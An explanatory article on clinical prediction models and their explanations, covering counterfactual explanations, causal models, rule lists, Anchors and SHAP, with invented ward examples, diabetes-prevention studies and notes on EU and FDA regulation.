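# Combining counterfactual explanations with rules and symbolic models in clinical AI

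## Clinical prediction models and the explanations they are given

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses data about a patient to estimate how likely an outcome is, such as a disease, a complication or death within a given time. The data may include age, blood pressure and laboratory results. Doctors used simple models on paper long before hospitals kept electronic records. Newer models learn from very large collections of those records, and many are too complex for their users to follow.

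Explanation methods are meant to make up for that. A rule explanation is a short list of conditions, all true of the patient, that guarantee the model's output or make it highly probable. A counterfactual explanation is a version of the patient's data, changed as little as possible, for which the model gives a different output. Researchers have combined the two to show both why the model gave its output and what could have changed it. Some have also added symbolic models, which reason with explicit facts, rules or an ontology (a formal catalogue of medical concepts and their relations) that people can read. Whether these methods help clinicians make better decisions is a separate question and harder to test.

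### Predicting deterioration on a ward

One task for clinical prediction models is to predict deterioration, which is when a patient on a general hospital ward suddenly gets worse and their short-term risk of death or serious harm rises substantially. This happens to up to 5% of hospital patients, according to *Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*. Late transfer to intensive care makes death more likely, so hospitals want a warning as early as possible.

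Traditional warnings of patient deterioration use a score, and the best-known British one is the National Early Warning Score, or NEWS2. *Prediction cardiovascular deterioration in a paediatric intensive care unit (PicEWS)* explains that NEWS2 assigns points to each bedside observation, and the total grades how abnormal the patient's condition is at that moment. A nurse can add up the points by hand, but the score produces many false positives. Joshi, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*, link these to alert fatigue, in which staff who hear too many alarms stop responding to them.

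Machine learning offers a more accurate alternative. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* describes a model for adult wards trained on 901,491 admissions to seven US hospitals. The model uses demographics, vital signs, laboratory values and items from nursing and medical documentation to estimate the risk that a patient will die or move to intensive care within the next 24 hours. Another ward model, built by an Australian team, predicts up to eight hours ahead whether a patient will trigger the hospital's existing early warning score. If both models displayed "high risk", the label would refer to a different outcome in each.

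These tools have become more accurate, but it is still unclear whether they help patients. The comparison of deep learning approaches cites work in which hospitals that used machine-learning warnings had lower mortality, but this is an association, and other changes in care could explain some of it. *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* reports that early warning scores often fail to improve outcomes once hospitals deploy them. An alarm helps a patient only if somebody acts on it, which is one reason people care so much about how the alarm is explained.

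### Opaque models and ways of explaining them

NEWS2 is an interpretable model, since anyone with the chart can retrace how the total was calculated. eCARTv5 is closer to an opaque model, meaning one that a user cannot follow from input to output. It uses gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another, fits each new tree to the errors the earlier ones left, and adds up the results. A single small tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions and is easy to read, but a sum over hundreds of trees is hard to follow. Interpretability is a matter of degree, and even a model made of if-then rules takes a long time to follow if it has 300 of them.

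A global explanation describes how a model behaves across all patients, while a local explanation accounts for its output for a single patient. For an opaque model, both kinds are usually post hoc, meaning that developers produce them after training by running a second procedure that probes the model without changing it.

Some post hoc methods build a surrogate, a simple model trained to imitate the opaque model, often only for patients similar to the one in question. The surrogate's fidelity is how often it agrees with the opaque model. If the two give the same output for 93 patients out of 100, fidelity is 93%, and for the other seven the surrogate explains a decision that the opaque model did not make.

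Other methods produce an attribution, which gives each input a score for its contribution to the output. Clinicians are most likely to meet this kind of explanation. Mesinovic and Zhu (2026), in *Clinical XAI*, reviewed 97 studies and found that SHAP, an attribution method that calculates its scores with a method from game theory, was the most popular for tabular health records, usually applied to tree ensembles. Only a minority of the studies reported any validation involving clinicians.

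In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues showed 14 intensive-care doctors and nurses a prototype screen for the Australian model. It listed patients at risk, their vital signs over the past 24 hours, and three factors behind each prediction, ranked by contribution. The team computed these factors with two post hoc methods. For one patient, the top factor from one method was the vital sign that later triggered the alarm, but none of the three factors from the other method matched it. Researchers call such conflicts between methods the disagreement problem. The prediction itself was correct, so a model can be right even when the explanation shown with it is poor.

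### An invented model and patient

Explanations are easier to judge when the model is small enough to check by eye. Here is one that works in three steps:

1. If lactate is at least 4 mmol/L, the output is high risk.
2. Otherwise, if the respiratory rate is at least 25 breaths a minute and systolic blood pressure is below 100 mmHg, the output is high risk.
3. Otherwise, the output is low risk.

Lactate can build up in the blood for several reasons, including too little oxygen in the tissues. Systolic pressure is the higher of the two blood pressure numbers. The thresholds are made up for illustration and are not meant for real patients.

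The patient, also invented, has a lactate of 4.5, a respiratory rate of 28 and a systolic pressure of 95. The lactate meets the condition in step 1, so the model outputs high risk and stops there. The patient would have met both conditions in step 2 as well, although the model never gets that far. Written as a single condition, the model is:

high risk = (lactate ≥ 4) or (respiratory rate ≥ 25 and systolic pressure < 100)

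An attribution for this patient needs a point of comparison. Here it is an unremarkable patient with lactate 1.5, respiratory rate 16 and systolic pressure 120, for whom the output is low risk. If the sick patient's values replace these one at a time, one of the replacements changes the output to high risk. Across the six possible orders, that replacement is lactate in four, respiratory rate in one and systolic pressure in one. SHAP is based on Shapley values, which average over these orders, so lactate scores 4/6 and the other two findings score 1/6 each.

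The ranking is sensible, and a clinician could reasonably look at the lactate first. But no one could tell from the three fractions that the lactate was enough by itself, or which values would have brought the output down to low risk.

### Three questions about one output

A clinician who sees "high risk" next to this patient's name may want to know why the model gave that output. It did so because the patient's lactate is at least 4. This is a fact about the model, and it is an exact and complete explanation because the model is so small. Rule explanations address the clinician's question directly, while attributions do so more loosely.

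The clinician may instead want to know which altered values would make the same model return low risk. Counterfactual explanations are designed to show this, but they again describe the model. They do not establish that lowering the lactate with treatment would make the patient safer, which depends on physiology.

Or the clinician may want to know whether the output is correct for this patient, and the model's workings are of limited use for that. Suppose the blood sample stood too long before the laboratory processed it. Blood cells go on producing lactate in the tube, so the true value might have been 3 when the laboratory measured 4.5. "Lactate is at least 4" would still be a faithful explanation of the output, but the output would be based on an inaccurate value. A faithful explanation can also accompany a wrong output when the patient has a condition that was rare in the training data,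 or when the clinician knows something that is not in the record.

Even with good data, a fairly accurate model is wrong about many of the patients it flags. At the 5% rate given above, 50 of 1,000 ward patients will deteriorate. A model that catches 80% of those 50 and raises a false alarm for 10% of the other 950 (both rates are invented) flags 40 patients who will deteriorate and 95 who will not, so about seven in ten alarms are false. The explanation of why the model flagged a patient can be accurate for all 135. To tell the 40 from the 95, a clinician needs other evidence: how the model performed on similar patients, whether the inputs are sound, and how the patient looks at the bedside.

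Explanation methods therefore mainly address why the model gave an output and what would change it. They can help with correctness indirectly, because a clinician who learns that a prediction depended entirely on the lactate result knows which test to repeat. They can also do harm, and Rahman and colleagues cite earlier research in which post hoc explanations convincingly justified wrong predictions, and in which users came to trust a model more without good reason.

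### What regulators ask for

The European Union's AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that device law requires an outside body to assess. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* concludes that this covers the vast majority of AI-enabled devices, including decision-support software. Manufacturers must make such systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately (Article 13), and must design them so that a person can oversee them and disregard their recommendations (Article 14). Neither article prescribes a type of explanation. As of late 2026, these duties do not yet apply to medical devices. In July the European Union adopted an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, that delayed their start from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It also directs the European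 Commission to specify, by August 2027, where manufacturers may skip individual requirements because device law already gives equal protection. A reform of device law that the Commission proposed in December 2025 would go further, applying the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent. The European Parliament's public health committee has kept most of that proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German technical inspection bodies, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that medical devices might be removed from the Act altogether.

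In the United States, software comes under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if it counts as a medical device. In 2016 Congress exempted decision-support software that meets four conditions, one of which is that health professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on it. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from 29 January, describes what would satisfy this condition: a plain-language account of the method, enough about the data and validation studies for clinicians to judge whether they fit their own patients, and notice of missing or unexpected inputs. In one of the guidance's examples, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the condition partly because clinicians cannot find out which key variables influenced the recommendation. The FDA thus wants clinicians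 to have help understanding why a model gave its output and judging whether it is correct for the patient, but its recommendations do not include a counterfactual.

Better explanations could not win a ward alarm this exemption. The FDA considers that clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis of an urgent recommendation, and that urgency worsens automation bias (the tendency to over-rely on an automated suggestion). Its examples of devices include software that analyses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings for signs of deterioration. The January text was still the final version on the FDA's website in September 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that in October the agency had not yet finalised separate guidance for AI-enabled devices but planned to do so over the coming year.

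## What a counterfactual explanation says, and how it differs from a treatment effect

Let x be the patient's data, f the model, and d(x, x′) the distance between x and an altered version x′. The counterfactual explanation is the x′ that minimizes d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x). If the model returns a risk score, the user sets a target, such as a risk below 5%, and looks for the nearest x′ that reaches it.

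Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) gave the idea its modern form in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. They wanted to explain automated decisions, such as loan approvals, in a way that people could use without understanding the model. If a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000, the explanation might be that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. The paper names one close forerunner, a method by David Martens and Foster Provost that looked for words whose removal from a web page would stop a classifier from labelling it "adult". That method could only delete words, while the 2017 method also handles measurements such as income or blood pressure.

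Training a model normally means adjusting its internal weights until its outputs fit the data. Wachter and colleagues keep the weights fixed and adjust the input instead, looking for the x′ that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the output they want. The first term penalises an output far from the target, and the second penalises distance from the real person. The number λ sets the balance between them, and they raise it step by step until the output is close enough to y′. The search can settle on a point that is only the best in its neighbourhood, so they repeat it from several random starting points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

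Computer-vision researchers were already doing nearly the same calculation to fool image classifiers, by finding the smallest change to a picture that changes its label. People can barely see many of these changes, and the altered picture seems to lie slightly outside the range of real images. Similarly, the nearest x′ for a patient may combine values that no living person could have, so the search also has to rule out impossible combinations.

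### Which patient is nearest

The invented patient from the previous section has a lactate of 4.5, a respiratory rate of 28 and a systolic pressure of 95. Lactate has to fall below 4 in any case, because the model flags every patient at or above that level. Say it falls to 3.9. The output is still high risk, since the model also flags anyone with a respiratory rate of at least 25 and a systolic pressure below 100. One more value must change, and there are two ways to do it:

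| Second change | Size in raw units | Size divided by spread |
|---|---|---|
| Respiratory rate from 28 to 24 | 4 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| Systolic pressure from 95 to 100 | 5 | 5/20 = 0.25 |

In raw units, respiratory rate needs the smaller change, so the explanation is "lactate 3.9 and respiratory rate 24". But this compares breaths per minute with millimetres of mercury. If the hospital recorded pressure in kilopascals, the same rise in pressure would be 0.67, and pressure would need the smaller change. Dividing each change by the feature's spread among patients removes the dependence on units. With a spread of 6 for respiratory rate and 20 for systolic pressure (both invented), the explanation for the same model and patient becomes "lactate 3.9 and systolic pressure 100".

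Wachter and colleagues show the same effect on real data. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average (GPA) and score on the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. For one student with a GPA of 3.7 and an LSAT score of 48, the network predicted an above-average result. They then searched for the nearest values that would give an average prediction. Using squared distance in raw units, they found an LSAT score of 45.9 and an impossible GPA of −1.6. After they adjusted for each feature's spread, the search gave an LSAT score of 33.1 and a GPA of 3.5.

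The distance they recommend adds up the absolute changes and divides each one by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is the typical gap between one person's value and the median:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Under this measure, the student kept the grade average of 3.7 and needed an exam score of 32.4, so only one value changed. Squaring the changes favors spreading them across features, because a change of 2 in one feature adds 4 to the distance, while a change of 1 in each of two features adds 2. With absolute values, both add 2. Spreading the change then doesn't reduce the distance, so the search can put all of the change into the feature that moves the output most.

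Explanations that change fewer features are easier to read and check, because a clinician can think through two or three altered values but hardly sixty. *FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) reports that the method under test changed 2.37 features per patient on average, while three older methods changed 11.87, 55.68 and 61.62. The highest of these figures came from the method of Wachter and colleagues, even though they prefer few changes.

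In the doctoral thesis *Counterfactual-based Recommendations for Prevention of High-Prevalence Chronic Diseases*, Lenatti (2026) lists nine properties that a good counterfactual should have and warns that improving one often makes another worse. Besides closeness and a small number of changes, the properties include validity (the change alters the model's output), plausibility (the altered patient could exist) and actionability (the changes involve only things that somebody could change).

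Age is the usual example of an immutable feature. DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations) is a method that can return several counterfactuals for one patient. When Lenatti let one version of it change any feature, it altered the age of 8 of 56 patients with prediabetes to improve their predicted outcome, and made 7 of them older. It also changed the sex of 3 patients. Developers can prevent this by fixing some features and letting others move in only one direction. For example, a smoker can become an ex-smoker but not someone who has never smoked. Later methods write such constraints in logic. Each constraint also shrinks the set of possible counterfactuals. If the invented patient's respiratory rate and blood pressure were both fixed, there would be no counterfactual, however far the lactate fell.

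Whether to hold a feature fixed depends on what the explanation is for. A counterfactual such as "if the patient were 20 years younger" is no use for choosing an action, but it may help someone checking the model, because it shows how heavily the model relies on age. In the law school example, the counterfactuals for black students changed their race to white, which revealed that the network's predictions depended on race. If Wachter and colleagues had held race fixed, the counterfactuals would not have shown this.

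### Several counterfactuals for one patient

A patient usually has more than one counterfactual explanation. For the invented patient, the model outputs low risk at any lactate below 4 if the respiratory rate is below 25 or the pressure is at least 100, so infinitely many altered patients qualify. Even if a developer keeps only those with no unnecessary changes, two remain, one with a lower lactate and respiratory rate and one with a lower lactate and a higher pressure. A model with 50 inputs may have a great many such explanations.

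A single counterfactual is therefore poor evidence about the features it leaves unchanged. A clinician who saw only "lactate 3.9 and respiratory rate 24" might conclude that blood pressure did not affect the output, even though raising it would also have changed the result. Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual that changes a person's race shows that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged does not show that the decision was independent of it. Their counterfactuals for white students never changed race, so anyone who read only those would have missed the bias.

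Some researchers suggest giving people several different counterfactuals. DiCE generates these by adding a term to the search that penalises similarity between them. But a screen on a busy ward has room for only one or two, so someone has to choose which to show. The developer often makes that choice in advance by setting the distance measure, which determines whether the clinician reads about breathing or blood pressure.

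The nearest counterfactual also lies just past the point where the output changes. At a lactate of 3.9 the invented patient is low risk, but a repeat measurement of 4.0 would make the patient high risk again. Chukwu, Schouten and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent*, object to minimal changes partly because small variations between measurements are unavoidable in clinical practice. They also point out that treatment unfolds over days or months. A recommendation would have to describe a sustained course of action, which a set of altered readings does not do.

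### Lower oxygen, lower predicted risk

A counterfactual describes the model, but is easy to mistake for advice about the patient. A counterfactual from a realistic ward model shows how much the two can differ.

Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, trained a neural network on 284,302 hospital admissions to predict death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, the same outcome that eCARTv5 predicts. They used the counterfactual method CoMTE to prepare explanations for a user study. For a high-risk patient, CoMTE replaces whole features with those of another patient from the training data, changing as few as possible, until the predicted risk falls below a threshold. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of risk. In the example they print, the counterfactual has a lower heart rate, a lower respiratory rate, a higher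 systolic pressure and a lower level of delivered oxygen.

The last change is the troubling one. Delivered oxygen is the share of oxygen in the air that the patient breathes in. Room air contains 21%, and staff increase the share when a patient's lungs cannot keep enough oxygen in the blood. A high value is thus a sign that the patient is very ill and that staff have already noticed. *Benchmarking Early Deterioration Prediction Across Hospital-Rich and MCI-Like Emergency Triage* (2026) found that supplemental oxygen was consistently among the strongest predictors in models of deterioration among emergency patients. A model trained on such records learns that patients on more oxygen die more often. It would return a lower risk for a lower oxygen value, but turning down the oxygen of a patient who needs it could kill them.

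Counterfactual explanations are likely to produce this kind of result because, by definition, every feature that the method does not change keeps its old value. If blood oxygen saturation is one of those features, the altered patient has the same saturation while breathing less oxygen. That describes someone with healthier lungs, who really is at lower risk, rather than the same patient after a nurse has turned down the oxygen.

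The other three changes have the same problem in a milder form. A fast heart rate and rapid breathing are often the body's response to an underlying illness. A large dose of an opioid would bring the respiratory rate down from 28 to 24, and the model's risk estimate might fall with it, but the patient would be worse off.

Preventing the method from ever changing delivered oxygen would rule out the dangerous interpretation, but it would also remove useful information. A clinician who learns that the prediction depends partly on the oxygen setting knows that the alarm partly reflects what the staff had already seen and done. The counterfactual is a correct and useful account of the model, but presenting it in a form that resembles advice makes it dangerous.

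Wachter and colleagues knew that their method ignored cause and effect. They accepted this partly because accurate causal models are hard to build and hard to explain to the public. They also noted that counterfactuals can be used to check the data for mistakes, where causal links between the features matter little because an error in one recorded value need not affect the others. Suppose again that the invented patient's blood sample stood too long and the true lactate was 3. The counterfactual requires two changes, so correcting the lactate alone would leave the output at high risk. A clinician can work that out without knowing any physiology. But Wachter and colleagues accepted that a medical professional choosing a treatment may need counterfactuals from an accurate causal model.

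### What a causal model adds

A structural causal model has one equation for each variable. The equation calculates the variable from its direct causes and a noise term, which stands for everything the model leaves out. Here is an invented one for a patient on oxygen, in which "damage" is a score from 0 to 10 that a radiologist gives to the patient's chest X-ray:

delivered oxygen = 21 + 4 × damage + noise₁

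saturation = 97 − 3 × damage + 0.5 × (delivered oxygen − 21) + noise₂

The first equation describes how staff give more oxygen to patients with worse lungs. The second describes how lung damage lowers saturation and oxygen raises it. Suppose the patient has a damage score of 5, is breathing 41% oxygen and has a saturation of 90%. What would the saturation have been on room air?

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of this theory, answers such questions in three steps, which *Towards Personalized Treatment Plan* (2025) lists as abduction, action and prediction:

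1. Abduction uses the patient's real values to work out the noise terms. The second equation gives 97 − 15 + 10 = 92 before noise, and the real saturation is 90, so noise₂ is −2. Something outside the model costs this patient two points.
2. Action sets delivered oxygen to 21 and discards the first equation, because an outside decision now fixes the oxygen level and the damage score no longer does.
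3. Prediction recalculates everything that depends on the change. Saturation is now 97 − 15 + 0 − 2 = 80.

On room air, this patient's saturation would have been dangerously low, at 80%. A counterfactual explanation that changed only delivered oxygen would have left saturation at 90%. With the same noise term, the equations give 90% on room air only if the damage score is about 1.7, so that explanation would have described a patient with much healthier lungs.

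A doctor could also ask a simpler question: what happens on average to patients with a damage score of 5 if they breathe room air? If the noise averages out to zero, the answer is 82%. That is an average for a group under an intervention, and it does not use the information in this patient's own reading. Pearl's hierarchy puts questions about patterns in observed data at the bottom, questions about interventions above them, and counterfactual questions about what would have happened in a particular case at the top. Counterfactual questions are the hardest to answer. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) argues that advice to an individual about how to get a different decision belongs at the top level, and that reasoning about interventions alone will generally not give the right answer.

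Once the new saturation is known, a developer can enter it in the prediction model together with the new oxygen level. The result shows how the model's output would change if staff turned the oxygen down. This is more realistic than changing one value and holding the rest fixed, but it still describes only the model. To find out whether the patient would live, the developer would need to add an equation for survival to the causal model. The treatment effect is the difference between the patient's outcome with a treatment and without it. No dataset contains this difference, because each patient either had the treatment or did not. This is called the fundamental problem of causal inference (Zahoor, Liò and colleagues, 2026, *Integrating probabilistic trees and causal networks for clinical and epidemiological data*). Randomised trials avoid this problem for groups by comparing similar patients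 who had different treatments.

The equations are also difficult to obtain. *Towards Personalized Treatment Plan* notes that they are hard to determine when there are many variables, and that methods for learning them from data may require the dataset to include every confounder, meaning every common cause of two variables. It therefore returns to the plain definition of a nearest x′ with a different output, which is a weak basis for a treatment plan. Zahoor and colleagues learn a causal network from data, but report that the result can depend on the order of the columns in the dataset. They therefore average many networks and use the result to build probability trees, whose branches clinicians can read like rules. They describe the links only as hypothesised causes.

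Researchers in medical AI also use "counterfactual" for a way of diagnosing patients. In *Counterfactual diagnosis*, Richens, Lee and Johri (2019) give the example of an elderly smoker with chest pain, nausea and fatigue. A program that ranks diseases by probability may rank emphysema highly because it is common among elderly smokers, although it is unlikely to have caused these symptoms. Their program instead uses a causal model of diseases and symptoms to calculate how many of the patient's symptoms would disappear if a given disease were cured. On 1,671 written cases it reached an accuracy of 77.26%, against 72.52% for ranking by probability with the same disease model and an average of 71.40% for 44 doctors. This counterfactual is about the patient's disease and is used to reach the diagnosis, whereas a counterfactual explanation is produced after a model has given its output and describes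 how that output depends on the input.

### Targets for preventing type 2 diabetes

Counterfactuals are most tempting to read as advice in prevention, because patients and doctors do try to change weight, blood pressure and blood sugar. Lenatti, Carlevaro and colleagues (2022) set out to produce such advice in *A novel method to derive personalized minimum viable recommendations*. They used Canadian primary care records from 2,791 patients who later developed type 2 diabetes and 2,791 who did not. All the measurements for the first group dated from at least a year before diagnosis. The ten inputs were age, sex, a diagnosis of hypertension, fasting blood sugar, body mass index (BMI), systolic pressure and four measures of blood fats.

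Their classifier draws one boundary around the high-risk patients and another around the low-risk patients, and leaves those in the overlap unclassified. To find a counterfactual, the method spreads 10,000 points through the low-risk region and picks the one nearest to the patient. It keeps age and sex fixed, and it can add a diagnosis of hypertension but not remove one. The same group has also extracted rules from classifiers of this kind.

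The nearest point lies close to the edge of the low-risk region, so a small fluctuation could put the patient back at high risk. Lenatti and colleagues therefore built a second version with a smaller low-risk region that contains fewer future diabetics. The size of the suggested change depends on how cautious the developers chose to be. For a 63-year-old woman with a fasting blood sugar of 6.2 mmol/L and a systolic pressure of 133, the first version set targets of 5.3 and 124, and the second set 4.5 and 114.

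In a comparison with DiCE, the first version found a counterfactual for 731 of 734 high-risk patients (99.6%), while DiCE found one for 454 (62%). The two methods were explaining different models, so the comparison is not decisive. DiCE was explaining a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, which had misclassified about a fifth of those patients. The more cautious version, which produced the examples that clinicians later judged, found a counterfactual for only 65% of its own, larger group of patients.

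Seven Canadian clinicians then assessed some of the targets in a survey. All seven agreed with the targets for the 63-year-old woman, which also lowered her BMI from 28.7 to 25. Those targets included a fall in her HDL cholesterol from 1.1 to 0.8 mmol/L, although the paper gives more than 1.3 as the optimal level for women. Three of the seven disagreed with the targets for a 55-year-old man, which lowered his BMI from 44.1 to 40. The main complaint was that the weight loss was too small to reduce his risk.

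Lenatti and colleagues reply that this is still a 9% reduction, and that they were looking for the smallest change a patient could achieve fairly soon. The survey had not told the clinicians what period the targets covered, which may account for some of the disagreement. But the complaint also applies to the definition of a counterfactual explanation, because a search for the nearest patient on the other side of a boundary returns the smallest change that crosses it, whether or not that change helps anyone. Lenatti and colleagues conclude that future versions should take medical guidelines into account.

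Lenatti's thesis tries to improve on this by adding cause and effect. One chapter follows 6,329 people with prediabetes, of whom 4,862 returned to normal blood sugar and 1,467 went on to diabetes. A neural network predicted the outcome with 79% accuracy, only slightly better than the 77% achieved by predicting a return to normal for everyone.

The thesis generates counterfactuals by combining DiCE with a method called CEILS. The combined method starts with a diagram of which variables affect which, based on expert knowledge and patterns in the data. For each variable, a small neural network learns to predict its value from its causes, and the part it fails to predict becomes that patient's noise term. DiCE then searches for the smallest shift in the noise terms that changes the predicted future. The variables are recalculated from the networks and the shifted noise terms, so if BMI falls,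 every variable that depends on it in the diagram changes too.

Lenatti compared counterfactuals with and without this causal step for the 56 patients who had one under every setting. The counterfactuals respected about 91% of the expected causal relationships with the step and about 72% without it. This score measures agreement with a reference causal model that Lenatti assumes is correct, so it does not measure whether the changes would work in real people. The causal versions also changed around nine features per patient, compared with one or two for plain DiCE. Changing more features is realistic because bodily measurements change together, but it makes the explanation harder to read.

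The recommended changes are hard to take as advice. The causal versions lowered BMI by 11 to 12 points on average, which for someone 1.70 metres tall means losing more than 30 kilograms. Few patients could lose that much, although the clinicians in 2022 had thought a four-point reduction too small. In more than half of the cases, the causal versions also changed whether the patient had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Only about 6% of the patients who went on to develop diabetes had COPD, so most of these changes presumably added the disease to patients whose health they were meant to improve.

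As in the oxygen problem, many of the counterfactuals moved a value in the wrong direction, raising LDL cholesterol, which doctors normally try to lower. Lenatti's explanation is that people on their way to diabetes often take statins, which reduce LDL, so low LDL goes with worse outcomes in these records. LDL still rose for nearly half of the patients in the causal versions, because a causal diagram does not remove a misleading pattern that the prediction model has already learned.

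Two other chapters of the thesis estimate what would happen to the patients themselves, without using the prediction model. In one, Lenatti simulated a lifestyle programme by lowering BMI and fasting blood sugar by about the average reduction achieved in the Diabetes Prevention Program, an American trial. The causal model estimated that this would prevent at least 15.1% of diabetes cases. It gave a range because the data were compatible with more than one answer.

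The other chapter uses equations for how the body regulates glucose. The program uses simulated glucose readings at six months and one year to narrow down a simulated person's insulin sensitivity and the state of the cells that produce insulin, then replays five years with different exercise plans. Some simulated people who developed diabetes on one 90-minute session a week would have avoided it on a more demanding plan. The equations do not account for age, sex or diet. Lenatti proposes testing them by giving such plans to real people at risk and following their progress.

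## Rules that explain a model and rules that are the model

Some prediction models consist entirely of rules, so a rule explanation is the part of the model that applied to the patient. Other models are opaque, and a second program has to find a rule that fits their behaviour. The two kinds of rule can look identical, but a clinician cannot rely on them equally.

### Rule lists, rule sets and decision trees

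The invented ward model is a rule list. The computer checks the rules from the top and stops at the first one whose conditions the patient meets. The rules in a rule set have no order, and the output is high risk if the patient meets the conditions of at least one rule and low risk otherwise. Written as a rule set, the ward model has two rules, "lactate ≥ 4" and "respiratory rate ≥ 25 and systolic pressure < 100". A decision tree is a branching series of questions. For the ward model, the first question is whether lactate is at least 4. "Yes" leads to high risk, and "no" leads to a question about respiratory rate and then, if necessary, one about blood pressure. Each end point is called a leaf, and the answers leading to it form a rule.

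Developers can turn any decision tree into a rule list, or the reverse, but the form affects how to read a single rule. Each rule in a rule set applies regardless of the others, while a rule in a rule list applies only to patients who matched none of the rules above it.

Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, built a rule list that predicts stroke in the year after a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. They used the insurance records of 12,586 Americans, 1,786 of whom (14%) had a stroke in that year. Their program first collected about 2,200 single conditions and pairs of conditions that were common enough to be useful, drawing on 4,146 diagnoses and drugs as well as age and sex. It then tried a long series of lists, adding, removing or moving one rule at a time, and favoured lists that were short and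 fitted the data. This is one of the results:

| Rule, in order | Risk of stroke within a year |
|---|---|
| Hemiplegia (paralysis of one side of the body) and age over 60 | 58.9% |
| Otherwise, cerebrovascular disorder (here a sign of an earlier stroke) | 47.8% |
| Otherwise, transient ischaemic attack (a "mini-stroke") | 23.8% |
| Otherwise, blocked or narrowed carotid artery without infarction | 15.8% |
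| Otherwise, altered state of consciousness and age over 60 | 16.0% |
| Otherwise, age 70 or under | 4.6% |
| Everyone else | 8.7% |

The third rule gives a patient with a past mini-stroke a predicted risk of 23.8%, but it applies only if neither of the first two rules does. If the same patient also has a cerebrovascular disorder, the prediction is 47.8%. A screen that showed only the third rule would leave out part of the reason for the 23.8% prediction.

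Letham and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who had a stroke than to a random patient who did not. The rule lists averaged 0.756. CHADS₂, a points score doctors already used, reached 0.721, and a random forest reached 0.774. Averaging the predictions of many rule lists raised the AUC to 0.775, but the result is no longer a single list that a person can read.

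### How Anchors finds a rule

A neural network contains no such list, so a rule explanation has to come from testing the network. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, introduced a method that does this for any model that a developer can run on chosen inputs. An anchor is a rule that is true of the patient and has high precision, meaning that the model nearly always gives the same output when the rule holds. If x is the patient, f the model and z a randomly drawn record, then for a rule A:

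precision(A) = probability that f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies A

coverage(A) = probability that z satisfies A

Ribeiro and colleagues require a rule to have a precision of at least 95%. Among the rules that meet this threshold, their method selects the one with the widest coverage because it applies to the most other patients.

Suppose an opaque model behaves exactly like the ward model, and a developer uses the records of 1,000 other patients to look for an anchor for the invented patient. Anchors requires continuous measurements to be divided into ranges, and the Alan Turing Institute lists the resulting arbitrary thresholds among the method's limitations. In this example, one of the lactate thresholds is 3.8. All the counts are invented.

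| Candidate rule | Patients who satisfy it | Of these, high risk | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory rate ≥ 25 | 200 | 80 | 40% | 20% |
| Systolic pressure < 100 | 120 | 60 | 50% | 12% |
| Lactate ≥ 3.8 | 100 | 96 | 96% | 10% |
| Respiratory rate ≥ 25 and systolic pressure < 100 | 40 | 40 | 100% | 4% |

The third rule passes, and the search skips the fourth because its coverage is lower. The clinician sees "lactate ≥ 3.8", although the model's threshold is 4. Four patients with a lactate just below 4 satisfy the rule, but the model still classifies them as low-risk, so the anchor is not globally consistent.

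Few records may satisfy a rule with several conditions, so the real method estimates precision by sampling instead of simply counting. For tables, it draws a record from a dataset, changes it to meet the rule's conditions, runs the model on the result and repeats this many times. It begins with single conditions, keeps the ten most precise, extends each by one condition and tests again. It takes more samples where two candidates are hard to tell apart. The estimate depends on the dataset, so a hospital with more patients just below the threshold would get a lower precision for the same rule.

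Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on tables about income, reoffending and loans, with three kinds of model. Average precision on new cases ranged from 93.4% to 99.7%, and average coverage from 1.1% to 28.6%. They also asked 26 students to predict what a model would do, and let them answer "I don't know". After seeing one anchor for the income model, the students answered only 43% of the questions, but all their answers were right. With LIME, an attribution method that uses a local surrogate, they answered 89% of the questions, and 68% of those answers were right. Knowing where an explanation stops applying is valuable in medicine, but anchors did not have a consistent advantage. On the reoffending data, about 98% of the students' answers were right after one explanation with either method.

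Anchors are least helpful for patients close to the model's decision boundary. In a model that predicted income, the anchor for a person with a 57% predicted probability of a high income had nine conditions, including age range, occupation and marital status, and did little more than describe that person. On a ward, borderline patients may be the ones whose alarms most need explaining.

### Three rules that look alike on a screen

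Suppose a screen displays "High risk: lactate is at least 4". If the model is a rule set, the computer executed this rule, and every patient who satisfies it gets the same output. If the rule came from Anchors, it approximates an opaque model, and a few patients who satisfy it may get a different output. If a developer mined the rule from patient records, it describes what happened to most patients with such a lactate, who deteriorated, and the model may have flagged this patient for another reason.

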